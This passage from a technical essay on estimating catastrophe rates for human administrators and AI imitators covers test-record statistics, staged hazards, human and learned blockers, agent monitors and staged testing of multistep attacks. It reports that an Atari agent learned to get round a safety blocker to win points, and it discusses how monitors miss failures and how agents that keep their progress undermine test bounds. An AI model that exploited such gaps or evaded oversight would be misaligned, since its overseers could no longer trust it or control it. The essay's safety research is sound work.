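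The table shows how this happens, using beliefs from an example in their other paper. The assessor is 75% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most one in 10,000. We add a 5% chance that the tests are perfectly correlated and the rate is just above one in 10,000. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the rate is exactly zero.

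| Clean tests | Confidence in the claim | Confidence if the 75% is on a rate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | 94% |

If the rate were one in 100,000 and the tests were independent, the chance of a million clean tests would be only one in 22,000. The record is much more likely if the test cannot reveal failures. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases might be too easy or that the judge might be missing failures. A system with a rate of zero would also pass every test, so belief in a zero rate keeps the assessor's confidence from collapsing. But that confidence then stops at about 94%, because clean tests can't distinguish a perfect system from a useless test.

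The collapse occurs in the worst case, where the tests are correlated only if the system fails the claim. An assessor who thinks easy tests are just as likely for a safe system would keep more of her confidence, but she would need a reason to think so. In practice, she should directly rule out the ways an unsafe system could have produced a clean record. She can plant invented catastrophes in the logs to test whether the judge catches them. If every backup worked in a million recorded shifts, she should suspect that the shifts were too easy.

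### Grounds for a strong prior about people

An administrator who deletes the customer database would gain nothing, would probably lose her job, and might be prosecuted, which is a good reason to think deliberate deletion is rare. This reasoning applies less to accidents and misunderstandings, so it doesn't support a belief that h is exactly zero. Training reduces accidents, but accident rates among trained people are the evidence for how much.

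The remaining source for a prior is the historical record. Suppose administrators everywhere have worked a billion shifts and reported 100 such deletions, a rate of one in ten million. A beta prior with that mean and a = 1 allows this company's rate to differ from the profession's. Another 10,000 clean shifts would lower the estimated mean by only 0.1%. The prior is in effect a much larger record collected by other people, so unreported deletions and different working conditions weaken it just as they weaken the company's own record.

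Permissions that block deletion are a better reason to believe that h is exactly zero, provided that they work.

### Whether the prior carries over to an imitator

Permissions carry over to the imitator and an engineer can check them, but motives and training carry over less easily. The threat of prosecution affects what Anna does, but an imitator trained on her logs learns only from the resulting actions. If the threat never changed her behaviour during the recorded shifts, the logs contain no evidence of it.

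The belief that a learned system's rate is exactly zero is also harder to defend. Salako and Zhao allow for a zero rate in a reactor's protection software, which may be simple enough to contain no faults. Because self-driving software relies on imperfect machine learning, they assume it has at least one fatal event per 10¹⁵ miles. If the imitator samples its actions from a softmax, every available action has a nonzero probability, so g can't be exactly zero when a catastrophic action is available.

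Developers could base the prior for a new imitator on earlier imitators, as with the old contrast agent and its replacement. They would need to know the earlier models' catastrophe rates, and a change in architecture or training data would weaken the comparison.

The company could also combine its belief about Anna with a belief about how well the imitator copies her. Suppose it is 99% confident that Anna's rate is below one in a billion, and 90% confident that the imitator is at least as safe as she is in deployment. It can then be at least 89% confident that g is below one in a billion. The conservative method counts the other 11% against the imitator. After 10,000 clean test runs, the 95% limit on g is 85 per million, which is 85,000 times one in a billion. Further clean runs would lower this limit only if they include the situations in which the imitator might act differently from Anna.

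## Evidence gathered where catastrophes are possible

On most shifts, a disk fills up with old logs, the backups are fine, and nobody has a reason to touch the customer database. Safe and dangerous administrators behave much the same on these shifts. If the company knows which situations could lead to a catastrophe, it can collect demonstrations in those situations instead.

### Splitting the rate

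Let q be the probability that a shift contains a hazardous situation, and r the probability that the administrator acts catastrophically when she is in one. If catastrophes happen nowhere else,

h = q × r.

Suppose the only hazard is a failed backup, which affects one shift in 1,000. The company stages 3,000 failed backups, and its administrators handle all of them without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, r is at most 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, so h is at most one in a million. Getting the same bound from ordinary shifts would take three million demonstrations without a catastrophe.

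About 3,000 of those three million shifts would have a failed backup, so the company would see the same number of hazardous situations either way. The other 2,997,000 shifts would show that catastrophes are rare when the backup works, which a company that splits the rate assumes without testing.

The calculation assumes that the company knows q, that every route to a catastrophe passes through a hazard on its list, and that people act in staged situations as they would in real ones. The table shows what happens to the bound if one of these assumptions fails.

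| Case | Upper bound on h, per million shifts |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1 |
| The company estimates q from 10 failed backups in 10,000 shifts | 1.7 |
| Lapses are ten times as common in real failures as in staged ones | 10 |
| There may be unlisted routes, and 10,000 ordinary shifts were clean | 301 |

The bounds of 1.7 and 301 each combine two separate 95% bounds, so their confidence is only 90%.

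The frequency of a hazard is the easiest of the three to establish, because hazards are far more common than catastrophes and usually end harmlessly. If a hazard never occurred in 10,000 shifts, its frequency is at most three in 10,000. Multiplying this by an r of one in 1,000 gives 0.3 per million. The result can be far below 3/n because it is the product of two small numbers.

The biggest problem is routes to catastrophe that the company hasn't listed. If they cause catastrophes at a rate e, then h is qr + e, and only ordinary shifts provide evidence about e. Showing that e is below one in a million takes three million ordinary shifts, which is the number the company was trying to avoid. It therefore needs some other reason to believe its list is complete. For example, it could require a key for every deletion and issue the key only during disk migrations. An engineer could then check that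 nobody can delete a database at any other time. Without such a lock, staging hazards doesn't help detect someone like Beth, whose lapses can come on any shift.

People may also take more care in a drill than in a real emergency. The company could stage failures without announcing them, but if it divided 3,000 staged failures evenly among 100 administrators, each would face 30 and probably become suspicious. Comparing behaviour in drills directly with real behaviour requires real failed backups, which occur only once in 1,000 shifts.

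If there are several hazards, the company should divide the stagings in proportion to how often each one occurs. Suppose failed backups make up 90% of hazardous situations and disk migrations the other 10%. With 2,700 stagings of failed backups and 300 of migrations, the bound is still one in a million. If only 30 of the 3,000 stagings were migrations, the bound would be about ten times higher.

The same split works for the imitator's rate g, and staging is easier because engineers can run the imitator on copies of a server with a failed backup. However, the imitator may enter hazardous situations more often than people do. Suppose backups fail on one shift in 1,000 because Anna tests them every morning. If the imitator skips these tests and backups fail on one shift in 100, g is ten times higher for the same r. The company therefore has to measure both q and r with the imitator in control.

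### Human labels on blocked actions

A person who watches a system and stops each catastrophic action just in time produces examples of catastrophic actions without any catastrophes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play three Atari video games by trial and error. For the first 4.5 hours, a human overseer watched every frame, replaced each action they judged catastrophic with a safe one, and penalized the agent. An image classifier, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over.

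The overseer counted it as a catastrophe when the agent moved its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or died on the first level in Road Runner. With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

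An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level and collect more points, so the agent had an incentive to die. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the new Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An imitator with fixed weights doesn't search for gaps like this, but one that developers then train for reward might.

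Blocking also remained necessary after the agent had mastered Pong, because it still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. As training continued, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, so a measurement at one moment would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour later in training.

The total labelling time is the time per label, times the number of observations per catastrophic attempt, times the number of attempts the Blocker needs to learn from. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. It was this short because the agent was a beginner that often attempted catastrophes. If only one observation in 100,000 had been catastrophic, as was the case once the agent had learned, labelling would have taken 110 days. It would take even longer for a good imitator of careful people. If the imitator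 proposes one catastrophic command in a million and an engineer needs ten seconds to check each command, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would take 38 years of continuous work.

Labels on blocked actions help estimate g because they record what the trained system tried to do. They don't help estimate h, since they don't show how often the overseer would act catastrophically. With a blocker in place, g is the rate of catastrophic attempts multiplied by the share that the blocker misses. A blocker that catches all 120 catastrophic attempts in a fresh test could still miss up to 2.5% of future catastrophic attempts. An imitator that makes one such attempt in 100 runs could then cause a catastrophe in one run out of 4,000.

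The method doesn't cover catastrophes that an overseer doesn't recognise or can't stop in time. Saunders and colleagues included only catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. In ordinary Pong, by contrast, the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the lost point.

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of real mistakes. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) learned a simulator from recordings of people, and trained an agent with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. It assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) applied a filter to a language model that continues short stories. A catastrophe occurred when the filter passed as safe a continuation that injured a character. The task was kept simple so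 that people without special training could recognise a failure.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) instead store each catastrophic action and the situation in which it happened in a table, and forbid every agent in the group from repeating that action in that situation. The table blocks only exact repeats, so the method assumes distinct, recognisable states. An agent must also make each mistake once before the table can block it, so the method cannot be the only protection against actions that are unacceptable even the first time.

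Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, apply step-by-step blocking to language-model agents that use tools. For each harmful sequence of actions, they mark the step at which the danger becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Their monitor learns to let the agent continue before danger is visible, to ask a question while an answer could still help, and to stop the agent when time runs out. This covers some catastrophes that build up over many steps. However, the labels for harmful steps came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

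Across five benchmarks, the monitor scored 53.0 on Youden's J, which is the percentage of unsafe cases caught minus the percentage of safe cases wrongly flagged. Other openly available monitors scored 46.2. At a score of 53.0, a monitor that caught every unsafe case would also flag 47% of the safe ones. Such a monitor could reduce g considerably but is far too unreliable to support a near-zero bound.

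### Signs of carefulness

People often slow down near danger, so a record with no catastrophes may still show where the demonstrator thought one was possible. Hanslope and Aitchison used this idea in their grid world with a cliff, where the player chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and otherwise in a random direction, and each extra level of care adds the same penalty.

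Suppose a player makes a single move beside the cliff, each level of care takes one point off the score, and a quarter of random moves go over the edge. The chance of a fall at care level c is 2^(−c)/4, so each extra level halves it. A player who chooses level 3 must think the penalty for falling is between 32 and 64 points, because otherwise a different level would be better. For a player who chooses level 10, the range is 4,096 to 8,192 points. Two players who both stay on the path can therefore reveal, through their levels of care, very different beliefs about the penalty for falling.

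In this game, an observer can calculate the accident rate from the player's level of care, without seeing a fall, because the game's designers chose the formula that links the two. At level 10, a player falls once in 4,096 moves on average. An administrator who spends ten minutes checking her backups is probably safer than one who spends ten seconds, but there is no such formula for calculating how much safer. The human player in the experiment was one of the authors and knew the rules.

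*Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (Oh and Matsubara, 2024) treats slow movement by a demonstrator as a sign that the task needs precision. Four people with experience in robotics used hand movements to guide a robot arm as it reached for a shaft between obstacles and threaded a ring onto a peg with 2 mm to spare. A network learned from these demonstrations how fast people move in each position. The method multiplies the precision inferred from this speed by the disagreement among several copies of the policy, and the robot returns control to the human when the product is too high.

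In both tasks, every training attempt with this method succeeded, compared with about 40% for a method that used disagreement alone. With the better of the method's two versions, the trained robot then succeeded without help in all 40 tests of each task. Even if the tests are independent, 40 tests without a failure give an exact 95% upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. The robot also got a lot of help during training, because the researchers set the threshold so that about half of the training situations counted as risky.

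The robot, like other imitators that ask for help when their models disagree, carries on if every copy of its policy makes the same mistake, no matter how slowly people move in that position. Oh and Matsubara also acknowledge that a demonstrator may hurry where precision matters, which would make their speed misleading.

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, used the distance that people keep between objects. They filmed seven short videos of a person safely moving one object around another and combined them with a language model's ratings of about 60,000 pairs of objects, such as a cup near a laptop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that two objects are safe within a distance d of each other is

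P(closer than d, given safe) × P(safe) / P(closer than d).

The videos provide the first term and the language model provides the second. The denominator covers unsafe situations as well, so nobody can compute it from safe videos. Chen and colleagues drop it by assuming that, apart from task and safety considerations, the distance between two objects doesn't depend on what they are. The result ranks risks but doesn't estimate how often accidents happen. In two test scenes, the safest and riskiest options in the rankings matched those chosen by 17 human participants. A company could use such a ranking to decide which hazards to stage first.

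Another clue is a tempting action that the demonstrator never takes. If deleting the database would have freed the most space in the least time, Anna probably had a reason not to do it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers constraints this way. The data fit many possible constraints, and the method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. The paper reduces this excess caution by using demonstrations of several tasks, since an action missing from one task may be normal in another.

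Signs of care are mainly evidence about h, because they show which hazards the demonstrator recognises and how seriously she takes them. They can also lower g if the imitator learns to slow down or ask for help in the same places. They don't bound either quantity on their own. They leave out every danger the demonstrator doesn't notice and any harm she intends.

### Testing a long task in stages

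Some catastrophes take several steps. To destroy the company's data permanently, an imitator might have to obtain a password, switch off the alarms, delete the backups and then delete the database. Testers would rarely see the whole sequence, but they can test each stage separately by setting up a server as it would be when that stage begins. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much these tests show about an AI agent that makes many attempts in deployment. A "clean sheet" is a record in which the agent failed every test at every stage.

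Their example uses results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for two early Gemini models on a four-stage task. Each model failed all ten unaided tests at each stage. If a model has the same probability p of passing any stage, it fails all 40 tests with probability (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives an upper bound on p of 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. At that bound, the model would pass all four stages in a row only about six times in 100,000. Forty failed tests of the whole task would give an upper bound of 8.8% on passing it, almost 1,500 times higher.

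The risk in deployment depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at one stage as an attempt. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Such a run can start at B − 3 places among B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)p⁴, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

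If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The table compares the two cases, using the largest p consistent with the clean record.

| After a failure | Ways to place four successes in 10 attempts | Chance of finishing in 10 attempts | Attempts with a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts again | 7 | at most 0.04% | 169 |
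| The agent keeps its progress | 210 | 0.8% | 10 |

After 11 attempts with progress kept, the chance of finishing is already 1.2%. After 169, it is above 99.9%.

The difference grows with the size of the deployment. To show that the chance of finishing a four-stage task within a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, testers need about 1,200 clean tests if each failure erases all the agent's progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. A company can therefore reduce the number of tests it needs by wiping stolen passwords, changed settings and the agent's notes after each failed attempt. If the agent can keep its progress at some stages but not others, the number of tests needed falls between the two figures.

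These tests give evidence about g. The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a stage or reach the goal another way, so it leaves out sequences that the testers didn't think of. The tests also don't help with a catastrophe that takes a single action, such as one command that deletes the database. With only one stage, there are no probabilities to multiply, so the required sample size is again about what the rule of three gives.

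The multiplication also requires that the imitator's chance of passing a stage never exceeds the tested p, whatever happened earlier. Suppose that in 5% of deployments the imitator sees an instruction that makes it pass every stage. Testing each stage separately would give a pass rate of 5%, and multiplying the rates for four stages gives about six in a million. The true chance of finishing is 5%, because an imitator that passes the first stage will also pass the others.

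Even if the agent behaves consistently, the server that engineers prepare for stage three may differ from one the agent reaches on its own. An agent that has just stolen a password has also seen where it was stored and what else was there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the assumption that results carry over from one server to the other the transport assumption, and they state that the tests don't check it. They cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from separate stages can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. Multilevel splitting avoids this problem by continuing from states the imitator has reached, but some runs must first get that far.
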